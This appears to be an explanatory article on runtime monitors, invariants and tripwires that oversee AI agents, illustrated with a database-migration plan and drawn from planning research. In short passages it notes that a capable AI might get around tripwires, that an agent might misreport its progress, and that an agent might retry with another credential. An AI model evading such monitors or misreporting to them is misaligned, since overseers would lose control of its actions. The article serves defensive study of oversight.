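# Plan-level invariants and tripwires as runtime monitors for AI agents

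## Plans, monitors and the conditions they check

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. People use agents for work that takes many steps, such as changing a codebase, arranging travel or moving data between machines. Before the work begins, the agent or a person writes a plan that gives the steps, in order, for achieving a stated result. Someone approves the plan once, at the start. The steps then run for minutes or hours, often with nobody watching, and some of them, such as deleting a database, cannot be undone.

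A plan can come with conditions that must hold while the agent carries it out, such as a spending limit, a table the agent may not change, or a deadline for a result. A separate program, the monitor, reads a record of what the agent does and checks whether the conditions hold. If a condition fails, the monitor can block a step, stop the run or call a person.

Monitoring of this kind is older than language models. Computer scientists have called it runtime verification since a workshop of that name in 2001, and researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center developed early tools for it, intended for spacecraft, rovers and avionics. With an AI agent, the monitor checks steps that the model generates during the run rather than steps that a programmer wrote.

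### An example: moving a customer database

A company keeps 1,000,000 customer records on server A and could keep them more cheaply on server B. It gives an agent the job of moving them. The purpose of the plan, meaning the result that the person who approved it wants, is that every customer can still reach their record, at lower cost. The plan has five steps:

1. Back up server A.
2. Copy the records from A to B.
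3. Compare the two servers.
4. Direct customer traffic to B.
5. Delete A.

During the move, customers can read their records but not edit them, so any write to either server comes from the agent or from another of the company's programs. After the fifth step, the backup is the only other copy of the data.

### Tool calls and traces

A language model only produces text, so the agent acts through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request made up of a tool's name and its arguments. In the example, the tool is a copying tool, and the arguments are server A as the source and server B as the destination. Ordinary software outside the model receives the request, runs the copy and returns a result, such as the number of records written or an error message. The model then receives that result, together with the task and the earlier results, and produces the next call.

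*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, represents an agent's plan as a sequence π = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ), where each aᵢ is an action such as a tool call. The agent generates the plan from a task description *t* and a history of observations *h*.

The trace is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and their results. It can differ a lot from the plan, since five planned steps may turn into several hundred calls once the agent has looked up table names, retried a copy that timed out and repaired a damaged file. Dantas and colleagues therefore define a plan as satisfying a safety property if the finite trace it produces satisfies that property. One of their examples is the rule that authentication must come before data access. Checking that rule requires looking at what happened before the data access.

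### Checking before, during and after a run

A monitor that can block actions sits between the agent and its environment, which in the example means the two servers, the network and the company's other systems. Every tool call and every result passes through the monitor. This differs from reading and approving the plan beforehand, and Dantas and colleagues compare the options by when the check takes place.

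A check before execution covers the whole plan and can reject it before anything irreversible happens, but it requires a complete plan. For the database, such a check could confirm that the deletion comes after the comparison, but not that the comparison will succeed or that the copy will cost what the agent estimated, because neither step has run yet. A check during execution examines each call just before it runs, or looks a few calls ahead. It still works if the plan changes along the way, but it cannot assess calls that the agent has yet to generate. A check after the run has the complete trace, which suits auditing, but it comes too late to prevent harm.

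Of the 38 studies, 15 check before execution, eight during it and six afterwards; the other nine have no defined time for the check. Most of the 15 need a finite workflow laid out in advance. The five steps of the database plan fit that requirement better than the several hundred calls that may carry them out.

Computability theory also limits what a checker can decide in advance. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. Their argument takes an arbitrary program and adds a harmful instruction at its end. The harm then occurs exactly when the original program finishes, so a universal harm detector would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable. The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, and a checker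 can still handle a restricted case such as a fixed workflow. A runtime monitor has the much smaller task of checking whether the next call, given the calls so far, would break a particular condition.

A monitor is still useful after a system passes an advance check. In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a programme at the British research agency ARIA, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that keeps an autonomous agent within agreed limits and requires a mathematical proof of the agent's safety before deployment. The proof relies on a model of the agent's surroundings, and the real surroundings may differ from the model. Dalrymple therefore also wanted run-time monitoring of the measurements on which the proof depends. If a proof about the database move assumed that server B had room for a million records, the monitor would watch the free space on B, which another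 team might fill in the meantime. In the programme's second thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before but kept run-time monitoring as an extra layer of defence.

Dalrymple also described a design whose safety argument depends on the run-time check. Before each action, a verifier must certify that a simple backup controller could very probably return the system to a safe state afterwards. If certification fails or takes too long, the backup controller takes over. The argument works by induction, because the previous certification already showed that the backup controller could very probably recover from the current state. In the database plan, a script that returns customer traffic to server A could serve as the backup controller as long as A exists. The deletion in the fifth step removes that option,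 which is a good reason to guard that step more strictly than any earlier one.

### Separating the proposer, the evaluator and the executor

Some AI safety proposals would build this division into the whole system. In Eric Drexler's "open agency", generative models propose many plans, independent critics help people select one, and task-focused agents carry it out under schedules and budgets. He contrasts this with a single agent that both plans and acts, and whose plans may stay hidden inside it. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by Dalrymple (davidad), similarly separates modelling the world and people's wishes, planning against that model, and acting in real time. Dalrymple later said his ARIA thesis had made the draft largely outdated, though he still considered the thesis an open agency architecture.

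The separation does not by itself restrain the executor. Drexler stresses that the model describes roles, and that one very capable system could fill all of them. The critics approve a description of a plan, but the executor issues its calls later, in circumstances the critics may not have foreseen. *Role Architectures*, a follow-up to the open agency model, adds that each role should have designated inputs and action spaces, which limits what an executor can do. Within those limits, the executor may still overspend or delete the right server at the wrong time. Someone therefore has to turn the approval into conditions precise enough for a monitor to check on each call.

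### Limits, forbidden changes and expected states

The person who approves the database plan attaches six conditions to it.

| Condition | Kind | When the monitor checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at most $200 | Resource limit | At every call that costs money |
| Never alter the billing table | Forbidden state change | At every call that writes data |
| Never delete A unless a comparison has passed since the last write to either server | Forbidden state change | At every call that would delete A |
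| Record counts on A and B are equal after the comparison | Expected intermediate state | When the comparison finishes |
| Traffic reaches B within six hours of the start | Expected intermediate state | When traffic arrives, or when six hours are up |
| No use of credentials from outside the project | Tripwire | At every call that presents a credential |

The resource limit and the forbidden state changes are plan-level invariants, which are conditions that must stay true throughout a plan or a named stretch of it. For example, the spending limit requires that c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ 200 after every call n, where cᵢ is the cost of the i-th call in dollars. Nine calls at $25 each total $225 and break the limit, but checking each call separately would not detect this.

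The two forbidden changes demand different things of the monitor. The billing table sits in another database, which the agent has no reason to write to, so the monitor can judge a call by its arguments: a call that would write to the table breaks the condition, whatever came before. The rule about deleting A depends on history. The monitor can enforce it by keeping a single yes-or-no value, which starts at "no", becomes "yes" when a comparison passes, and returns to "no" whenever anything writes to A or B. It lets the deletion through only if the value is "yes". (Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events, can state the same rule in one line.)

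An expected intermediate state is a condition that should be true at a named point if the plan is working. A failure doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has done harm. If A holds 1,000,000 records after the comparison and B holds 999,200, customers are not yet affected, but the copy is incomplete and the next step would send them to a server missing 800 of their records. An agent can break the six-hour condition by doing nothing, in which case no tool call marks the moment of failure, so the monitor needs a clock as well as a trace.

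In one possible run, the trace and the monitor's own bookkeeping might look like this:

| Tool call | Result | Total spent | Comparison still valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back up A | Backup complete | $20 | No |
| Copy A to B | 1,000,000 records written | $90 | No |
| Compare A and B | Servers match, counts equal | $95 | Yes |
| Direct traffic to B | B serves customers after four hours | $97 | Yes |
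| Correct 12 addresses on both servers | 12 records changed on each | $97 | No |
| Delete A | Blocked by the monitor | $97 | No |

In the fifth call, which was not in the plan, the agent fixed 12 misspelt addresses it had come across. The fix seems helpful and breaks none of the conditions, but it makes the earlier comparison out of date. A mistake in the fix could have damaged a record on B, and after the deletion no live copy would remain to check it against. The monitor therefore blocks the deletion, and the agent compares the servers again for another $5. If they match, the deletion can go ahead. A reviewer who had read only the original plan would have seen a comparison in step 3 and a deletion in step 5, and would have had no reason to object.

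### Tripwires

A tripwire is a condition whose violation stops the run or calls a person, because it signals that something is seriously wrong. The tripwire in the example, that no call ever presents a credential from outside the project, is logically an ordinary invariant, but a violation suggests a more serious problem and so needs a different response. An agent that reaches the $200 limit may have met a higher network charge than it estimated, but an agent that presents another team's password has used access that nobody gave it for this job. If the monitor only refused the call, the agent could try a different password. The cause may be innocent, such as an engineer leaving the wrong key in a configuration file, and a person can find that out while the run is stopped.

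The philosopher Nick Bostrom established the term "tripwire" in AI safety in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as one way of limiting what a dangerously capable AI can do. Alfonseca and colleagues summarise the proposal as triggers that automatically shut the AI down if it becomes too dangerous. A chapter summary from the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, describes Bostrom's types of tripwire. Behavioural tripwires are detectors placed around a confined AI that react if it tries to get out, for instance by radio. Ability tripwires are regular tests that lead to a shutdown if the AI shows a new skill or improves suspiciously fast. Content tripwires monitor the AI's internal processing for changes such as a new representation of its final values. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 13* add that developers might run such tests without the system's knowledge and set up "honey pots",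 tempting opportunities that would expose an AI with bad intentions.

The rule about outside credentials is a behavioural tripwire in this sense, but on a far smaller scale. Bostrom had in mind shutting down and destroying a whole development project, whereas this monitor halts one database move. The Alignment Forum's *Tripwire* entry defines a tripwire as a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment in an advanced AI and shuts it down. That is narrower than the definition used for plans, which lets a monitor stop a run over a stray password without establishing that the agent is misaligned. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) instead uses the word for an ability, such as guiding a nonexpert through making a biological weapon, that would oblige the developer to have stronger safeguards in place. AI companies set capability thresholds of this kind in their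 safety policies under various names.

A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 13* suggested something closer to an expected intermediate state. The AI would halt and wait for instructions once it was 99.95% sure that it had improved its objective by at least 1%, so that people could see where it was heading before much had happened. Under this suggestion, the AI itself judges when to stop. In the database plan, the monitor makes that judgement from the record counts and the clock, so a mistaken or dishonest progress report from the agent does not change when the checkpoint occurs.

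According to the IEET summary, Bostrom saw two weaknesses in tripwires. An advanced AI might get around one in a way its designers had not anticipated, and developers might lose patience with repeated stops and undermine the safeguard themselves. The second problem can arise even when the AI is not superintelligent. If the credential rule halts the company's migrations every week because of the same misplaced key, somebody will eventually switch the rule off.

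## Deriving the conditions from the reasons for each step

The person who approved the database plan wrote its six conditions by hand. More conditions follow from the plan's structure. Each step is there because it produces something that a later step or the final result needs, and a program with a record of those reasons can work out what must be true at each point of the run. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, have built monitors this way since the early 1970s.

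### The monitor of the robot Shakey

Shakey was a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that moved between rooms and pushed boxes. One program, STRIPS, planned its actions, and another, PLANEX, supervised them. STRIPS needed a description of every action that listed three kinds of statements: preconditions, which must be true before the action can run; additions, which the action makes true; and deletions, which it makes false. The precondition for pushing a box through a door, for example, is that the robot and the box are in a room with that door. The action adds the statement that both are in the adjoining room and deletes the statements that gave their old positions.

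Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, explained how PLANEX turned a finished plan into conditions. For each point in the plan, it computed a kernel, a minimal set of statements that must be true there for the rest of the plan to work. It worked backwards from the kernel after the last step, which contains the statements that show the task to be complete. The kernel before any step contains that step's preconditions, plus everything in the following kernel that the step does not itself add. A box that plays no part in the remaining steps appears in no kernel, so it doesn't matter if somebody moves it.

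Before every action, PLANEX tested the kernels from last to first and stopped at the first true one. If that was the kernel after the last step, the task was complete. If it was an earlier kernel, PLANEX ran the step directly after it. If no kernel was true, PLANEX called STRIPS to make a new plan. This rule let the robot skip steps that had become unnecessary and repeat steps that had failed.

Fikes worked through an anticipated run in which the robot has a map with several errors and must push three boxes together. The robot sets off for box 1 and bumps into a box that is missing from the map. The same kernel is still true, so PLANEX repeats the step and the robot takes another route. Box 1 turns out to be next to box 2 already, so PLANEX skips the step of pushing it there. The robot then finds the door to box 3's room closed. Now no kernel is true, so STRIPS plans a detour through two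 other doors that rejoins the original plan just before its last step.

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) puts all the kernels of a plan in one "triangle table". The table has a row for each step and one for the goal, and a column for the starting state and one for each step. The marked entries in a cell are the statements that the column's step supplies and the row's step needs. The kernel before step 3 consists of the marked entries in row 3 and every row below it, in the columns to the left of step 3. The table separates the effects the plan needs from side effects, and a statement that belongs to several kernels needs only one test. PLANEX searched for a kernel that held, starting from the end of the plan, so it also corrected some of the planner's blunders. If a plan contained a step and then another that undid it, the robot skipped both.

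### Working backwards through the database plan

Later systems annotated plans in similar ways. Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, showed that these annotations all amount to regression, which means working backwards from a goal through the remaining steps to find what must be true now for them to succeed. For actions with preconditions, additions and deletions, and a set of statements ψ that should hold after action *a*, the set that must hold before it is:

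R[ψ, a] = (ψ \ ADD(a)) ∪ PRE(a), provided that *a* deletes nothing in ψ.

The condition that must hold before the action is ψ without what the action produces, plus what the action requires. If the action deletes something in ψ, no starting state can make ψ hold afterward.

Fritz and McIlraith wrote the annotation in a more general logic, so that it also applies to richer descriptions of actions. For a plan α₁, …, αₘ with goal G, step *i* carries the condition

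Gᵢ(s) = Rₛ[ G(do([αᵢ, …, αₘ], s)) ∧ Poss([αᵢ, …, αₘ], s) ].

Here *s* is the present situation, do([αᵢ, …, αₘ], s) is the situation after all the remaining steps, and Poss means that each of those steps can run when its turn comes. Rₛ expresses the whole requirement in terms of the present situation. They proved that a monitor using PLANEX's rule with these conditions runs step *i* exactly when the plan from step *i* onwards will still reach the goal and starting from any later step would not.

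Applying this to the database move requires a description of the five actions.

| Step | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up A | A is readable | A backup exists | – |
| 2. Copy A to B | A is readable; B has room | B holds a copy | B has room; the copy is verified |
| 3. Compare | A is readable; B holds a copy | The copy is verified | – |
| 4. Direct traffic to B | The copy is verified | Traffic goes to B | – |
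| 5. Delete A | A backup exists; the copy is verified; traffic goes to B | A is gone | A is readable |

The goal is that the copy is verified, traffic goes to B and A is gone. For the first condition, the monitor uses the yes-or-no value it already keeps for the deletion rule. Deleting A does not reset this value.

The list of conditions that must hold before step 5 leaves out "A is gone", because the deletion will produce it, and adds the three things the deletion needs. The list for step 4 also leaves out "traffic goes to B", because step 4 will produce it. Working back to the start gives a list for every step. Regression also works on the $200 spending limit, by subtracting the expected cost of each remaining step: $20 for the backup, $70 for the copy, $5 for the comparison and $2 for redirecting traffic.

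| Point in the plan | What must hold | Spent so far, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | A is readable; B has room | $103 |
| Before step 2 | A is readable; B has room; a backup exists | $123 |
| Before step 3 | A is readable; B holds a copy; a backup exists | $193 |
| Before step 4 | The copy is verified; a backup exists | $198 |
| Before step 5 | The copy is verified; traffic goes to B; a backup exists | $200 |
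| At the end | The copy is verified; traffic goes to B; A is gone | $200 |

Some of these conditions give earlier warning than the ones the approver set. An agent that has spent $130 before the copy is still within its limit but cannot finish the plan without exceeding it, and the monitor can report this before the agent spends another $70. Similarly, the plan doesn't use the space on B until step 2, but the condition that B has room already applies before step 1, so the agent doesn't have to pay for a backup before finding out that B is full.

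PLANEX's rule also handles the 12 corrected addresses. After the correction, traffic goes to B, both servers hold the records and a backup exists, but the copy no longer counts as verified. The conditions for the end, step 5 and step 4 all fail, but those for step 3 hold, so the agent compares the servers again. If they match, the conditions for step 5 hold, and the agent moves to the deletion without redirecting traffic again.

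The table also has gaps. It has no condition on server A after the comparison, because no later step reads from A. But customers read from A until step 4 finishes, so if A failed just before then, every condition in the table would still hold while nobody could reach a record. Regression finds only the conditions that the result depends on, but the approver also cares about service during the move, so that needs a separate invariant. Regression cannot produce the bans on altering the billing table and using outside credentials either, because the plan works equally well whether or not the agent respects them.

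### Causal links and protection monitors

A causal link is a record that one step produces a condition which a later step needs. The triangle table for the database plan is a list of its causal links:

| Needed by | From the start | From step 1 | From step 2 | From step 3 | From step 4 | From step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | A readable | | | | | |
| Step 2 | A readable; room on B | | | | | |
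| Step 3 | A readable | | Copy on B | | | |
| Step 4 | | | | Copy verified | | |
| Step 5 | | Backup | | Copy verified | Traffic to B | |
| Goal | | | | Copy verified | Traffic to B | A gone |

Each link covers a stretch of the plan. The backup has to survive from step 1 to step 5, although steps 2, 3 and 4 never touch it. A monitor that only checks each step's preconditions before it runs and its effects afterwards would check the backup after step 1 and then not again until just before the deletion. If somebody erased the backup in between, the monitor wouldn't detect the loss until that second check.

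Reece and Tate (1994), in *Synthesizing Protection Monitors from Causal Structure*, made this argument for plans in which days can pass between producing a condition and using it. They generated a monitor from every causal link and kept it running until the condition was used, because early detection leaves time for a repair. They worked on transport plans for an imaginary island, where a typical link recorded that a vehicle had to be in a certain town when a later step needed it.

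Their records have five fields: a reference tag, the condition, its required value, the step that needs it, and the step or steps that supply it. The execution program turns each record into a monitor, which stays inactive until the run reaches the part of the plan that the link covers. The monitor expires once the run has passed the step that needed the condition. While active, it compares the condition with its required value whenever the program's model of the world changes.

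Two rules prevent false reports. If the step that supplies a condition has not run, the monitor ignores a wrong value, since the condition may not hold yet. If that step ran and failed, another part of the program handles the failure. The monitor therefore reports only cases in which something else has undone a finished step's work.

For the condition that the verified copy on B is intact, such a monitor could look like this:

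| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Tag | Link 3–5 |
| Condition | B's records match the fingerprint taken when the comparison passed |
| Required value | True |
| Step that needs it | 5, delete A |
| Step that supplies it | 3, compare |
| Becomes active | When the comparison passes |
| Expires | When the deletion has run |

(A fingerprint here is a short number that a program calculates from all the records and that would almost certainly change if any record did.) In the example run, this monitor reports a violation as soon as the agent corrects the 12 addresses on B. The deletion rule in the first set of conditions reacts to this only when the agent tries to delete A, which could be the next day. The fingerprint can also reveal damage that involves no tool call, such as damage from a disk fault, if somebody pays to read B often enough.

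The table shows two more links from the same comparison, one to step 4 and one to the goal, and each needs its own record. The link to the goal matters most after the deletion, when B has the only live copy.

Reece and Tate also used protection monitors for plans that people approve in phases. Suppose the company authorises steps 1 to 3 today and wants to decide on the rest tomorrow. Overnight, the monitor can guard the backup and the verified copy that the later steps need, even though nobody has approved those steps yet.

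### Reasons for rejecting the alternatives

Planners also have reasons for rejecting other plans, and those reasons can stop being true. Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998), in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, had a planner record the reasons for all its decisions and monitor the features of the world those reasons depend on. "Plan-based" monitors cover the plan under construction, much as kernels do. "Alternative-based" monitors cover options the planner found but did not pursue. If the company would have preferred a third server, C, but C was full, an alternative-based monitor watches the free space on C, even though C is not in the plan.

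Within both classes, some monitors watch preconditions that the planner could bring about by adding steps. Others watch "usability conditions" that it cannot influence, such as clear weather for landing a helicopter. Another type watches the membership of a set. This type is easy to overlook in the database plan, where "copy every customer table" would become a list of the tables that exist on A when the agent plans the move. If another program creates a new table an hour later, the agent can copy every table on the list and still leave customers' data behind. A monitor on the set would report the new table. Depending on what has changed, the planner may add steps, remove steps or switch to one of the alternatives.

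Veloso and colleagues tested this in a planner called Prodigy by changing the problem while it was still planning. Their first test used an artificial problem whose solution was a chain of steps, each of which could use either of two resources. They varied the chain's length through a parameter from 1 to 30, and made a much shorter solution possible after 0, 10 or 20 planning steps. The planner with monitors switched to the shorter solution and finished sooner, though it saved less time when the change came late. In a second test, they removed a resource that the current plan relied on. With monitors, the planner produced a correct plan instead of a faulty one.

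They also ran examples from military planning in which the goal was to make a river impassable. When a new crossing appeared, the planner added the task of destroying it, and when a crossing went out of use, it dropped the steps for that crossing. The experiments show that the mechanism works on small problems. The researchers called them preliminary and had not yet developed a method for deciding which changes deserve a response.

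Fritz and McIlraith applied a similar idea during execution. Their system stores with each step the regressed goal, the alternatives the planner considered, and formulas for what each alternative would cost in the current situation. When a price changes, the monitor recalculates only the formulas that include it. In one set of tests, an agent had to buy goods at several markets, and the experimenters changed one fact at a time, producing 2,574 cases. The monitor was on average 209 times faster than replanning from scratch, and was slower in only eight cases.

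The monitor confirmed that the plan was still the best in 1,785 cases and found it unworkable in 105. It flagged the plan for replanning in the remaining 684, but about half of these flags were unnecessary, because the old plan was still the best in 340 cases. Fritz and McIlraith accepted this because a more exact test would have required more planning. For the database, such a monitor would compare the price of B with the price of staying on A. If B became more expensive than A, the conditions for every step could still hold, but the move would no longer save money.

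### Plans that leave the order open

The database plan puts the backup before the copy, although neither depends on the other. Suppose the agent makes the copy first. B then has no room for a second copy, and there is no backup yet. The condition for step 1 fails for lack of room, those for steps 2 and 3 fail for lack of a backup, and those for steps 4 and 5 fail too. PLANEX's rule would require a new plan, even though the agent only has to make the backup.

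In *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression*, Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2011) solved this for partial-order plans, which specify only the orderings that matter. They regress the goal through every permitted order and call the plan viable if at least one order ends in a sequence of steps that can start from the present state. If the copy comes first, the condition before the backup is that A is readable and B holds a copy, and both are true.

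Earlier systems for monitoring partial-order plans watched the causal links of the current execution and tried to repair the plan, or make a new one, when a link broke. Muise and colleagues instead ask whether some other permitted order of the steps still works, so a broken link need not matter if another step can supply the same condition.

Since *k* unordered steps have *k*! possible orders, the method shares work between orders and compiles the conditions into a diagram. To find the next action, the program follows one path through the diagram, testing one fact at a time. Even for plans with a single order, using the diagram was 2 to 17 times faster than testing the conditions in turn. On standard planning problems, the partial-order monitor could continue from up to 2.5 times as many states as a monitor with a fixed order, though on some problems there was no improvement.

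The differences were larger on problems designed to have few orderings. In one of these, the researchers made a random fact false at every time step. The partial-order monitor always reached the goal, while a monitor with an unfavourable fixed order succeeded less often as plans grew longer. However, *k* independent steps produce 2ᵏ − 1 different conditions, and the method became unwieldy above about 15 such steps.

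Regression is also harder when no single action sets the fact that matters. For example, whether customers can reach their records depends on other facts, such as which server receives the traffic and whether that server is running. For facts derived from others in this way, *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (Little and Muise, 2026) computes conditions that are sufficient for the rest of the plan to work but may be stricter than necessary. A monitor that uses them can therefore report a failure when the plan would still have worked. The method cut the number of variables to watch by up to 70%, and in several test domains the monitor recovered from unexpected changes more than half the time.

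### Looking backwards and looking forwards

Regression starts from the goal, but a monitor can also start from the steps already taken and predict what the world should look like by now. Researchers in goal reasoning, who build agents that can set themselves new goals when something unexpected happens, call these predictions "expectations". *Is Everything Going According to Plan?* (Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder, 2019) sorts them by what the agent compares with the observed world.

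| Expectation | What the monitor checks | A weakness, in the database plan |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Effects of the last step and preconditions of the next | Misses the loss of the backup while step 3 is running |
| State | The whole predicted state | Reports an unrelated change on B that affects no step |
| Informed | Accumulated effects of the steps so far | Misses the loss of room on B before the copy, since no step produced the room |
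| Goal regression | Everything the remaining steps and the goal need | Misses waste that does not yet endanger the result |
| Goldilocks | Informed and goal regression together | Has more to check than either alone |

The paper's examples involve a robot that switches on beacons. If an opponent switches one off after the robot has moved on to other steps, a robot with immediate expectations does not notice, but a robot with state expectations does. The robot with state expectations also reacts to a patch of mud nowhere near its route.

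*Monitoring GDA Agent's Expectations Generated from Durative Effects* compares kinds of expectations in a simulated version of this task, extended to actions that take time. A rover had to light three beacons on a grid. At each time step, it had a 2% chance of damage that made it burn more fuel and could make it lose some of the separate fuel for lighting beacons. In 27% of 200 trials, agents with informed expectations attempted an action they could no longer carry out, typically lighting a beacon without the fuel for it. Agents with regression expectations avoided such failures but used the most fuel, because they did not notice the damage until it threatened the plan. Agents with Goldilocks expectations avoided the failures and used the least fuel.

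The database plan has the same weakness if a fault makes the copying tool cost $100 instead of $70. The total after step 2 is then $120, which is below the regressed limit of $193, so a monitor that checks only that limit has no reason to intervene. Comparing the total with the forward prediction of $90 reveals the problem. A person drawing up conditions can therefore use regression and causal links to identify what must stay true, and forward predictions to check whether the steps are working as described.

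### Where the descriptions of actions come from

All these methods depend on a declared model of what each action needs and does. Fikes stated that a true kernel guarantees success only if the actions have the effects in their descriptions. If the copying tool also overwrites an old table on B and its description omits this, no one who needs that table can get a warning from regression.

Leaving out a need can be just as harmful. Suppose the description of step 5 does not mention the backup. No later step is then listed as needing a backup, so none of the conditions include it. The conditions for step 2 are already true at the start of the run, so PLANEX's rule would skip step 1 and begin with the copy. The run would then have no backup, which the approver regards as the main protection against a mistake.

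Shakey's programmers could describe its few actions by hand. Language-model agents choose from large collections of tools, documented mostly with ordinary prose and a list of arguments. *Contract2Tool* (2026) notes that systems usually take descriptions of preconditions and effects for granted, and studies how to learn them from observable evidence about the tools. *Soteria* (2026), a system that checks agents' plans and tool calls, aborts the run if a tool's result contradicts its declared effects, because it relied on those effects when it checked the plan.

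Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, derive much of the model automatically. Their system, CGAP, reads the formal list of inputs that accompanies each tool. Every required input becomes a precondition, namely that a value for it is available, and every output becomes an addition. For a tool *c* with inputs In(*c*) and outputs Out(*c*), the action has:

- preconditions: Available(In(*c*)) together with any extra preconditions that a person has written;
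- additions: Available(Out(*c*)) together with any extra effects;
- deletions: only those that a person has written.

A language model translates the user's request into goals, and an ordinary search program finds the shortest plan. For example, a user might ask for Monday's weather in Paris and Nice and Tuesday's weather in Nice. The forecast tool needs coordinates and a date, so the plan has one city lookup, one date calculation and three forecasts. The model records only that some coordinates are available, because their values are unknown until the lookup runs. During execution, a language model adds the second lookup and the second date calculation, and a fixed program accepts each addition only if the rest of the plan remains valid.

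That program also checks each call's preconditions before the call runs, and requires every argument to come from an identifiable source, such as the user's message or an earlier result. A separate language model then judges whether each result answers the request. Shrestha and colleagues proved that if the search tries every possibility and finds no plan, no sequence of calls that passes these checks can complete the request. The proof applies to the derived model, so it doesn't cover cases where that model lacks an output that a real tool returns.

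They compared CGAP with a plain agent, which simply calls tools until it replies, on four benchmarks. The figures are scores out of 100, for the plain agent and then for CGAP:

| Language model | ToolSandbox | ComplexFuncBench | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 52.3 → 81.2 | 47.6 → 58.0 | 34.0 → 52.0 | 47.4 → 61.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.6 → 83.1 | 53.2 → 64.0 | 48.0 → 62.0 | 33.3 → 44.7 |
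| GPT-5 mini | 72.4 → 86.3 | 60.8 → 66.0 | 56.5 → 62.5 | 64.9 → 73.7 |

Further tests with gpt-oss-20b help explain the gains. Some ToolSandbox tasks involve tools that work only in a certain state. For example, sending a message requires mobile service to be on. On these tasks the plain agent scored 62.8 and CGAP scored 98.4. Giving the plain agent the same rules as written notes raised its score to 79.6, so knowing the rules accounts for about half of the difference. A simpler planner that ignored deletions scored 8.9 points below CGAP on these tasks. It did about as well as CGAP on the other three benchmarks, whose models have no deletions.

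The benefit also depends on the language model. When Shrestha and colleagues had a language model write the plan instead of the search program, ToolSandbox scores fell by 16.8 points with gpt-oss-20b, but by less than five with GPT-5 mini, the strongest of the three models. On the other benchmarks, GPT-5 mini planned about as well as the search program. All three are small models, and a leading model may gain less from having the search program plan for it. A monitor needs the declared model for a different reason, to check the agent's calls against it.

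For that use, little of the model can be derived automatically. A tool that deletes a server takes the server's name as its input, so CGAP would derive only one precondition for step 5, that a server name is available. The tool's list of inputs doesn't mention a backup, a verified copy or the direction of customer traffic. The researchers also wrote the rules about device states in ToolSandbox themselves, and they list this burden among the method's limitations. For the database plan, someone who knows why the deletion must wait has to write those three preconditions.

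## Writing the conditions so that a machine can check them

Before a monitor can check that the deletion of server A waits for a comparison, someone must write that rule in a form with exactly one meaning. Several systems for monitoring AI agents use linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977. LTL adds operators for the order of events to ordinary logic, which has symbols for "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→).

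### Four temporal operators

The smallest parts of a formula are propositions, which are true or false of each call in the trace. For the database plan, *delete* is true of a call that would delete server A, *write* of a call that writes data to A or B, and *match* of a comparison that finds the two servers identical. The monitor can evaluate *delete* before the call runs, but it can evaluate *match* only after the comparison returns its result.

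Four operators cover most conditions on plans:

| Operator | Reading | True at a given call if |
|---|---|---|
| G p | Always p | p is true of this call and every later one |
| F p | Eventually p | p is true of this call or a later one |
| p W q | p, weak until q | p is true of every call from this one until q becomes true, or of all remaining calls if q never does |
| O p | Once p | p is true of this call or an earlier one |

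A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first call. The ordinary "until", U, is stricter than the weak "until" because p U q also requires q to become true at some point.

Pnueli's logic describes endless traces, but an agent's run ends. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a system that turns company manuals into monitors, therefore uses a version for finite traces, in which F p requires p to become true by the last call. This changes what some formulas mean. On an endless trace, G F *backup* means that the agent will keep making backups forever, but on a finite trace it means only that the last call is a backup, because there is no later call for "eventually" to refer to.

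A monitor also has to judge unfinished traces. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses four verdicts for this: true so far, false so far, true for good and false for good. "Traffic eventually reaches B" is false so far while the agent is still copying, and becomes true for good when the traffic arrives. "Always leave the billing table alone" is true so far, and becomes false for good if the agent writes to the table. The monitor blocks a call only if the call would make a condition false for good. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks "eventually" conditions after the run, since no unfinished trace can refute them.

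### The database conditions as formulas

The six conditions from the database plan look like this:

| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| Spend at most $200 | G (total ≤ 200) |
| Never alter the billing table | G ¬alter_billing |
| Never delete A unless a comparison has passed since the last write to either server | (¬delete W match) ∧ G (write → (¬delete W match)) |
| Record counts are equal after the comparison | G (compare → count_A = count_B) |
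| Traffic reaches B within six hours of the start | F≤6h traffic_B |
| No use of credentials from outside the project | G ∀c (present(c) → project(c)) |

The part of the deletion rule before the "and" forbids deleting A until a comparison passes, and the part after it renews the ban after every write.

In the example run, the agent corrected 12 addresses between the successful comparison and the attempt to delete A. The formula in the table is false for this trace, because the correction restarts the ban and no comparison follows it. A shorter formula, G (delete → O match), requires only that a successful comparison occur somewhere before any deletion of A. It is true for this trace, so a monitor using it would let the deletion through.

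Only the billing and deletion rules are plain LTL. The other four formulas contain dollar amounts, record counts, hours or a variable *c* that stands for any credential, and plain LTL has none of these.

### Tying an approval to one object and one period

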